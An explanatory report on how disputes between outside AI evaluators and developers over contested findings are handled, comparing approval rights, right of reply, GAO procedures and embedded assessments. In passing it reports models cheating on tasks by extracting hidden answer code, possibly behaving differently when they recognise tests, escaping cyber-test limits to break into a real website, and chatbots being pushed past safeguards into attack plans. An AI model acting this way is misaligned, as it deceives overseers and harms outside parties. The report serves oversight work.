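# Resolving disputes between external auditors and AI developers over contested findings

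## What external evaluators do and how their findings come to be disputed

An external evaluator, or auditor, is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. These developers are mostly companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A finding is the evaluator's conclusion about a model, safeguard or company practice. It is contested if the developer disputes its facts, method, meaning or publication, and someone then has to decide what to publish.

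Companies now rely on outside evaluators more than they used to. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. It also reported that it had begun letting staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, see much of what its own employees see. METR's reports are unusually useful for studying disputes because many open with a note on the terms under which METR wrote them.

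Disagreement is to be expected in a field this young. Cotra, who works with the evaluator METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about such risks are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove.

### Testing, reviewing and working from outside

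Some evaluators run their own tests. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, using access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). METR based much of this judgment on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

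Other evaluators review the developer's risk report without running tests. In this report, the company argues how much danger its models pose, and the evaluators check whether the evidence supports its conclusion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report of August 2026, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". There can be a lot of evidence to review. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR counted seven categories of public evidence, including capability tests, an audit of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and the behaviour of models already in use.

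An evaluator can also work without the developer's help or permission, using only what is publicly available. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. METR labels its evaluations on its website as either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and its June 2025 tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen carry the second label.

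The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts the same activities by purpose. An assessor can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, examining their design, or tracing the whole argument from the results to the safety claim. It can check how robust the developer's conclusions are by using its own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. It can also lend expertise to the developer's internal team, in which case there may be no separate finding to contest.

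Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating new facts and analysing existing evidence. Buck thinks the two require different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. This is probably the most important distinction for disputes, because the two kinds of work lead to different disagreements. When a developer rejects a new fact, someone can rerun the test that produced it, but more test runs may not help when the developer rejects an analysis and is defending its own reasoning.

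### What each level of access shows

An evaluator using the public interface tests the released model as customers use it, with the safeguards switched on. If a request is refused, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter stepped in. However, outsiders can repeat the work for as long as the company keeps the model available.

Evaluators can learn more when they have access to an unreleased model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" one (apparently with safeguards removed), both through an API, which lets programs send requests to each other. OpenAI also supplied the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up its own test software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator can use these to look for abilities that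 the safeguards would hide and to check whether the model reasoned about being tested, but not to see how the company uses and monitors the model internally. METR worried that further training might only teach models to evade the company's monitoring, and wrote that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out.

External evaluators sometimes get access to a company's internal documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report, which included confidential and hazardous details. When METR later reviewed a report on the risk that AI might automate research, it also obtained a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

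METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on the fullest access so far. It covers an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR had also tested through the API. METR refers readers of the API evaluation to the assessment for the broader picture because the assessment draws on "much more internal information". Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely.

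So an evaluator with access to more evidence may be able to publish less. Buck calls the practice of turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", but means the term neutrally and plans to replace it. When a developer contests such a conclusion, outsiders cannot judge who is right. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust them not to lie but don't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

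Access also differs from independence. *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Bogen, 2025), ties independence to whether the developer controls which systems the evaluator examines, what questions it may ask and how much it discloses. An evaluator with only a customer account may be highly independent by these criteria and still miss the problem.

### The life of a finding

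An external evaluation starts with an agreement or decision about what to examine. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Limits like these prevent some disputes, because neither side can fairly cite the evaluation on a question that METR left out.

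The evaluator then tests the model in a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that surround the model during a test. Every choice about the harness can change the result. METR noted in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that the exact wording of task instructions may influence how often a model cheats.

The evaluator then writes a draft, which the developer usually sees before the public does. Depending on the contract, the developer's rights over the draft range from pointing out mistakes to a veto. METR sent participating companies a courtesy copy of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* one week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice and not as a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Comments at this stage can improve a text without weakening it. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method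 after hearing from Anthropic, and report that none of their conclusions changed.

An evaluator's findings may appear on its own site or in the developer's system card, the document a company issues to describe a new model. METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation appeared in both. The developer can then reply in public, revise its own documents or stay silent.

In the last stage, either the evaluator or the developer may need to correct its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. One assessed the text as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the original review, and promised a further update if anything in Anthropic's public revision materially affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic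 responded.

### Five kinds of dispute

A developer can object at any of these stages, and different objections take different steps to resolve. The examples in the table are invented.

| Subject of the dispute | Example | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A factual error | The evaluator writes that 12 engineers answered a company survey; the developer says 21 did. | The survey file |
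| How the test was run | The evaluator reports that a model fails most day-long coding tasks; the developer answers that the harness cut it off after an hour. | Transcripts of the runs, and a rerun without the time limit |
| What the result means | A model behaves well in all 500 tests; the developer credits its training, and the evaluator suspects that the model recognised the tests. | New tests for which the two explanations predict different results, or records of ordinary use |
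| Which standard or threshold applies | A policy requires extra safeguards once AI "doubles the pace of research"; the evaluator counts experiments and the developer counts discoveries. | The policy's wording, any definition written before the test, and the developer's past practice |
| What may be published | The evaluator wants to print a prompt that defeats a safeguard; the developer fears that attackers will copy it. | Whether the prompt is already public, whether the developer has fixed the flaw, and whether the finding stands without the prompt |

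Disputes over factual errors are usually easy to resolve if someone outside the company can see the record, but they seldom involve only factual errors. In its review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also argued that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. Anthropic could easily correct the count, but that would not resolve the larger objection.

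Rerunning an evaluation can help settle a dispute over method, but reruns are hard to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often difficult to get. Model outputs also vary from one run to the next even when nothing else changes. A single rerun with a different result therefore proves little, and the two sides would do better to agree in advance on how many runs to make.

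When the two sides disagree about what a finding means, no existing evidence may be able to settle the dispute. In the summary of its sabotage review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since the model might have behaved differently because it knew it was being tested. Both sides can also be unsure. METR wrote of its October assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared its uncertainty.

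An evaluator and a developer can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. More testing helps resolve such a dispute only if both sides interpret the threshold the same way. Bogen recommends that, before testing, evaluators define the range of acceptable results or the level that would cause concern. This would take little effort and prevent many of these disputes.

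Disputes over publication are awkward to settle because whoever judges a redaction has to read the passage that the developer wants to withhold. Anthropic described its redactions to the October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but the public cannot check whether the redactions fit it without seeing the missing text.

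The five kinds of dispute can overlap, and the parties may disagree about which kind they are having. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when the cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement. A disagreement about which scoring procedure to use would therefore also be a disagreement about what the score is supposed to mean.

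There are four main views on who should decide when a finding is contested. The first is that the developer should approve what the evaluator publishes, because it knows which details are confidential or dangerous. The second is that the evaluator should decide and the developer should have a right of reply, which lets it respond in print before or at publication but not change the finding. The third is that a body neither side controls should decide. The fourth is that no one needs to decide, as long as publication is required by a fixed deadline and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

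## The view that developers should approve what evaluators publish

OpenAI has required several evaluators to get its approval before they publish. METR told readers of its posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of each post. Anthropic has also held a veto over a METR review.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the fullest defence a developer has given of approving what evaluators publish. It starts with the access evaluators need. For GPT-5, organisations testing for biological and cyber risks used versions of the model with and without its safeguards, and several others read its raw chain of thought. A full record of such tests could contain instructions for an attack or technical details that a competitor could use.

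Evaluators can also give secrets away without noticing. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and about confirming that METR does not have access to something, since a listener can work out by elimination what it does have. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames and keeps a log of slips and near misses. If even an organisation this careful makes slips, it seems reasonable for a developer to want to read the text before the evaluator publishes it. The developer may also be the only one who knows which harmless-looking details would help a rival.

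Developers also argue that they can catch evaluators' mistakes, because they know how they trained a model and how they meant people to run it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An evaluator who does this with a model built to work through long tasks may report a weakness of the test as a weakness of the model. The developer would rather point out the error before publication than argue about it afterwards.

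The last argument is that companies might limit evaluators' access if they could not stop damaging disclosures. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release, and it provides more access only when an evaluation requires it. If companies offered only this default access, evaluators and the public would learn less. This argument is the hardest to check because it depends on what companies would do under rules they have not accepted.

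### What OpenAI's contracts require

In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its contracts. They allow an evaluator to use its work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and the evaluator does not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI for review and written approval, even if it meets the other two conditions.

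The contracts define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, and almost anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology. The definition also covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, so a finding about an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information from the moment the evaluator makes it. It extends to "versions and snapshots" of models, which matters because evaluators often test an early version that differs from the one customers get. Information is exempt if it was already public, if the evaluator already had it, or if the evaluator rightfully received it from someone else.

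The duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field, where METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were only seven months apart. The duty also doesn't cover results from non-commercial research on the publicly available version of a model. The excerpt with the two-year limit and the research exception refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", while the others refer to a "Supplier", so it may come from a different type of contract. It's unclear whether both provisions apply to every evaluator.

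OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, and states that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). OpenAI's payment rule removes an obvious incentive to please the company, but OpenAI could still pay an assessor in full and refuse to approve publication of a finding.

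OpenAI says its review is meant to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published excerpts don't limit the review to that purpose. They contain no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, no deadline for its answer and no way to appeal.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

A review that METR published in October 2025 shows how OpenAI used this power. It concerned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and fine-tune it (train it further). Before releasing the model, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that an attacker could do by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. OpenAI wanted to know whether this could bring the model to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The experiments covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity.

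METR checked OpenAI's methods but did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of another model, o4-mini, after the same kind of fine-tuning. METR could recommend only additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, and its recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

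METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI stated in its model card that it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on bringing out capabilities, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and no credit, even partial, for the one suggestion on safeguards. METR's post gives both counts without explaining the difference. At the least, OpenAI's approval did not stop METR from publishing a less flattering count than the company's.

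One of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the result on this test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. METR asked for further checks. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. Outsiders can evidently improve a developer's measurements too, so the argument from accuracy doesn't favour developers alone.

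The main disagreement was over what "High" means. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it weighs test results, threat models and safeguards holistically. METR asked again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", or limits set in advance, for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. The two answers are compatible if the thresholds are one input to a broader judgement, but readers cannot check how close the model came.

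METR's draft had also cited differences between the published paper and the paper's earlier draft as evidence of how OpenAI responded to the request for criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit in a footnote, and wrote that its conclusions and takeaways had not changed.

This edit may not have protected anything that needed to be secret. In METR's account, OpenAI's stated reason was that the material came from a draft, and it did not claim that the differences were hazardous or valuable to competitors. The differences may have been trivial, or they may have shown OpenAI becoming less specific about its criteria, which readers would have wanted to know. METR's complaint about the missing criteria stayed in the text, so readers could still see the disagreement, but they couldn't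 see part of how it developed.

The cuts to METR's earlier report on GPT-5 are easier to defend. Sato, replying to readers on METR's behalf, said they were longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details and wording from an "assurance checklist", and context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. A competitor might learn something from long extracts of raw reasoning, but the case for removing context about the interim report is weaker, at least from the outside. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

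Publication review affected the gpt-oss post less than the decisions OpenAI made before METR started writing. OpenAI left the question of release out of the scope it set, and it never gave METR the thresholds. Removing the company's right of approval would have restored a sentence or two about the draft without fixing either gap.

### Tighter conditions for outside testers in 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers gained another reason to want control over outside evaluations. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access. It identified 19 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. At Irregular, a security testing firm, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated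 test to the internet. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how the company agrees on the scope of risky evaluations and judges requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. By November, OpenAI had moved some of its most sensitive outside work onto its own premises. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab's staff will work at OpenAI on equipment that OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand.

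These are sensible precautions. Better control of the test itself would have helped in both incidents, while reading a draft report would have prevented neither. A developer can have that control without any power over the text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security. If so, companies can protect many of their secrets by controlling the working environment, and they need to rely less on publication review.

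Security conditions can still affect a finding. A developer that refuses to lower a safeguard for a test also limits what the evaluator can learn about the model underneath. The Transluce agreement addresses this by having Transluce report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

### From approving facts to approving conclusions

The main objection to developer approval is that a right to correct facts can become a right to approve conclusions. OpenAI's contracts require a single approval for the whole text. If an evaluator writes that a company's tests provide only weak evidence of safety, the company may sincerely consider the sentence inaccurate and withhold approval on those grounds, even though the disagreement is over interpretation. An evaluator that wants to publish while the model is still current may soften the sentence without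 being asked.

OpenAI replies that it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that METR, Irregular and Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) have all published after such a review. The gpt-oss post supports this, since a company intent on removing criticism would have been unlikely to leave in METR's statement that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its most important safety threshold. METR also reported that the review had not changed its conclusions about either GPT-5 or gpt-oss.

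But this evidence comes only from texts that OpenAI approved. If the company had blocked a report, the public might never have heard of it, since the contracts make both the evaluator's work and their own terms confidential. A right to quit an assessment before publication without announcing it, known as silent exit, would make blocked reports even harder to detect. The published reports also gave OpenAI fairly little reason to object. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, and the gpt-oss review did not address whether OpenAI should release the model. These reports don't show what OpenAI would do with one that advised against a launch.

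### How the terms changed in late 2026

OpenAI has since loosened its control over some publications. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports on principles the company issued in September, which would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Apollo's terms appear in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and in a thread quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table compares Apollo's and Transluce's terms with the earlier contracts.

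| | Contract excerpts of November 2025 | Pilots of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | OpenAI approves it in writing | Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI may request redactions |
| Grounds for cuts | None named | Confidential information; for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI gives written permission | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
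| Terms of the agreement | Confidential | Apollo and Transluce may explain their conditions publicly |
| Disagreements | No procedure named | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The new terms weaken the argument that companies will give evaluators access only if they can approve what they publish. OpenAI gave Transluce and Apollo deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and asked for less control over their texts. But it was under pressure to do so, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The pilots' terms may also not extend to ordinary pre-release testing, where METR was still subject to OpenAI's approval in June.

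It's also unclear how much a "request" for redaction differs from a demand. Transluce expects that redactions could limit its ability to share the full evidence for its claims, which suggests that it cannot simply refuse them. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a useful safeguard because a developer that has evidence removed can't also hide the removal.

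Some of the developer's control now applies to the evidence evaluators can use rather than the text they publish. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak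 to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The tightest remaining restriction applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of them. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its public report can cover only released models. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model and OpenAI disputed it, the committee could read both sides. The public could learn that OpenAI's restrictions had affected Transluce's conclusions, but not what Transluce had found.

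## The view that evaluators should decide and developers should reply in print

On this view, the evaluator sends the developer a draft and sets a deadline for a response. By then, the developer can point out factual errors, ask the evaluator to remove specific confidential or hazardous details, and write a reply. The evaluator corrects its mistakes, decides what the evidence shows, and publishes the reply with the finding.

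The argument for this arrangement is that the developer often knows the facts best but also has the most to lose from an unwelcome conclusion. A right of reply lets the evaluator use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer a veto. It also lets readers see the disagreement, whereas if the developer must approve the text, they may get only the wording that both sides could accept.

METR's one-week courtesy copies partly follow this approach, since the company gets notice but no promise that METR will print its reply. Government auditors have worked out the full approach in much more detail.

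### How the US Government Accountability Office handles objections

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and programmes for Congress. The agencies don't hire it and can't veto its reports. GAO also writes the government auditing standards, often called the Yellow Book, which many other public auditors in the United States follow.

Before GAO finishes a draft, its auditors usually meet agency officials to confirm the key facts. They then send the draft to the agency, which normally has 7 to 30 days to comment. Federal law allows more than 30 days only if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the delay is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO cannot delay a report because the agency missed the deadline.

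The agency can respond with technical comments, such as a corrected date or a clearer description of a computer system, which GAO works into the text where it agrees. It can also send a formal letter stating its position on the findings and recommendations, which GAO prints in an appendix. If the letter disputes several points, GAO can number them in the margin and answer each one under the same number. The main text usually summarises the exchange as well, so readers can match each objection to its answer without relying on either side's account of the other's argument.

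The Yellow Book requires auditors to assess whether an agency's objection is valid. If good evidence supports the objection, they must change the report. If they still disagree, they must explain why in print. If the agency refuses to comment or takes too long, auditors can publish without its comments, but they must tell readers that it did not comment. When they leave out confidential or sensitive information, they must disclose the omission and why it was necessary.

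Federal law adds a requirement that AI evaluators could easily copy. If an agency's comments lead GAO to make a significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation, the final report must describe the change and give the reason. METR voluntarily did something similar when it disclosed the cut that OpenAI had requested in its gpt-oss review. After publication, the agency must also tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about GAO's recommendations.

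The process works less well when the audited body controls the evidence and won't hand it over. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported on a review of six agencies that had given access to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access to their systems or whether it had followed security rules, and two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO could publish that agencies had withheld records. But the right to decide what the evidence shows is much less useful to an evaluator who can't get the evidence, and most AI evaluators, unlike GAO, have no legal powers.

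### What the companies told GAO about its chatbot tests

In the spring of 2026, GAO applied a version of this process to AI companies by covertly testing whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan a violent attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) concluded that all four produced feasible information once investigators got around their safeguards. The developers did not know about the tests at the time, so they could not influence the design.

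GAO interviewed officials from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, printed each company's comments in a separate appendix, and included a section headed "Third Party Views and Our Evaluation". Siegel (2026) reports in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* that GAO also shared its findings with the companies on request.

The companies mostly avoided directly denying the findings. Alder (2026) reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* that they generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every misuse. All four also said their products had improved since the tests. Google told GAO that it had tested earlier models, OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI described its continuing work on safety.

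Google's point is consistent with the finding, which concerns what happened in the spring, but it is relevant to GAO's broader conclusion. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes GAO's warning that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. GAO released the report in November, when its evidence was about half a year old. The companies' answer therefore deserves some weight in judging how risky the current models are, but not much, because a company's statement that its safeguards have improved is weaker evidence than a test of them.

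Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described discussing more than 300 prompts that GAO had submitted with another of the four companies. The company's representatives said about a third of the responses were harmless answers, another third were refusals, and others steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh accepted that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but replied that "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

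Both sides could be right. The company was describing how often its safeguards worked, and GAO had asked whether a persistent user could get past them. If a bank vault resists 299 attempts and opens on the 300th, the owner can truthfully report a very high success rate even though the money was stolen. Readers who have both statements can see this without technical training. They would have learned less if the company could have required GAO to add the refusal rate to its conclusion, or if GAO had left the rate out.

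Anthropic made the most substantial objections. It told GAO that it could not verify the findings, and Alder reported that it also disputed the comparison between the models. But in a letter that Mascaro quotes, it did not dispute the finding that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and it said it took that finding seriously.

Comparisons between the platforms call for caution because GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios and ran the experiment only once per platform. A difference between two platforms could therefore come from the scenario, from chance, or from how the investigator phrased a request. This is a serious objection to ranking the four products, but only a weak one to the claim that all four gave way, because a single success shows that a platform can give way.

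Anthropic's complaint about verification is harder to assess. To prevent misuse, GAO withheld the prompts and the most dangerous details from the public, and it labelled the platforms A to D instead of naming them. Withholding the hazardous material seems right, but the anonymous labels weaken the right of reply. Readers can see what Anthropic wrote and what happened on Platform B, but they can't tell whether Anthropic was responding to what happened there. A company also can't reply usefully to material it hasn't seen. An evaluator that withholds transcripts from the public should at least offer each developer its own transcripts in private.

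The tests also offer a model for redaction. The UK AI Security Institute has summarised a post by its Canadian counterpart that argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for details such as hazardous datasets and insights into defeating safeguards. GAO made similar cuts itself. The risk that a report will help attackers is a good reason to remove such details, but it doesn't follow that the developer must be the one to remove them.

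### Notice to rated companies and contested scores

Some private organisations that judge companies also let them respond, usually less formally than GAO does. European Union law requires this of credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. An agency must tell the rated body about a rating during that body's working hours, at least one full working day before publication, and include the main grounds for the rating so that the body can point out factual errors. An earlier version of the rule required only 12 hours' notice.

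The EU rule is narrower than GAO's process. It gives the borrower a chance to correct facts, but no right to have an answer printed beside the rating. The agency must also disclose whether it showed the borrower the rating and amended it afterwards. This disclosure is a single sentence that takes the agency almost no effort, and investors can learn from it whether the borrower's comments made a difference.

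A dispute in August 2011 shows that a very short notice period can expose a factual error without settling the disagreement over the conclusion. Standard & Poor's, one of the largest rating agencies, showed the US Treasury a draft explaining why it planned to lower the government's credit rating. Within hours, Treasury officials found an error of about $2 trillion in its projection of the national debt. The agency corrected the figure and lowered the rating the same evening, saying the error had not materially affected its decision. The Treasury publicly accused it of changing its reasons to keep its conclusion.

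The notice kept the error out of the published analysis. That doesn't settle whether the agency should have changed its conclusion. An evaluator can reasonably keep a conclusion after losing one piece of evidence for it, if the remaining evidence is strong enough. But readers should be able to see that the evidence was lost, and in this case they found out because the Treasury told them. An AI developer might be unable to disclose such a change if its contract with the evaluator made the draft confidential, so the contract should allow both sides to describe significant changes.

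AI companies have gone through a similar process with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and other institutions first published in 2023. The index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as whether they describe their training data. For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies from public information and then let each company contest particular scores, which most did. The researchers made the final decisions, and the totals changed little.

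Indicators of this type suit a reply process well. If a company believes it deserves a point for disclosing the energy used in training, it can send a link to the page where it did so, and the researchers or anyone else can check it in minutes. A finding that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests is much harder to rebut with a link, so the index's experience provides little evidence of how well the process would work for disputes over how to interpret a finding.

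In the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices before scoring. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to more than 16 indicators. A company that wants a better score may publish new evidence to get it, a benefit of involving companies that the usual arguments about fairness leave out.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, involves companies earlier in its AI Safety Index. It sends them a questionnaire, adds their answers to the public evidence, and asks a panel of independent experts to assign grades. Companies can therefore make their case before the experts grade them, though some did not return the questionnaire in 2025. The method avoids a long argument over a draft, but a company answering the questionnaire doesn't yet know what the graders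 will criticise, so it may not address the point where its evidence would have mattered.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A shared standard could especially help small evaluators, because an evaluator that objects to a developer's contract can point to terms its peers also expect. If each evaluator negotiates alone, the developer can choose the one that asks for the least.

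The forum has also endorsed embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company. OpenAI is piloting this kind of work with Transluce and Apollo. GovAI makes the most detailed proposal for these assessments. It recommends that the evaluator publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope of the work, the findings and supporting evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would see each report before publication and have a "narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information".

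The evaluator would keep editorial control, as Transluce does in its pilot, and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the report's conclusions. If a developer redacted the name of a monitoring tool, the evaluator could write that this doesn't affect the conclusions. If the developer redacted the share of attacks that the tool misses, the evaluator could warn readers that they can't check the report's main conclusion.

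The two sides may still disagree about whether a number is sensitive. The developer may think that publishing the miss rate would help attackers, while the evaluator considers it the most important result in the report. A narrow definition will make such disputes less common but won't eliminate them. The evaluator's main protection is then the statement about materiality, which lets the evaluator keep the conclusion and tell readers that some of the evidence for it is missing.

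GovAI would give the developer duties as well as rights. After each report, the company would publish a response saying which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, and would report periodically on its progress. The company would also make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. These duties resemble the duty of US agencies to tell Congress what they have done about GAO's recommendations. They improve on a bare right of reply, which would let a company stay silent about an embarrassing finding, or answer the easiest criticism and ignore the rest.

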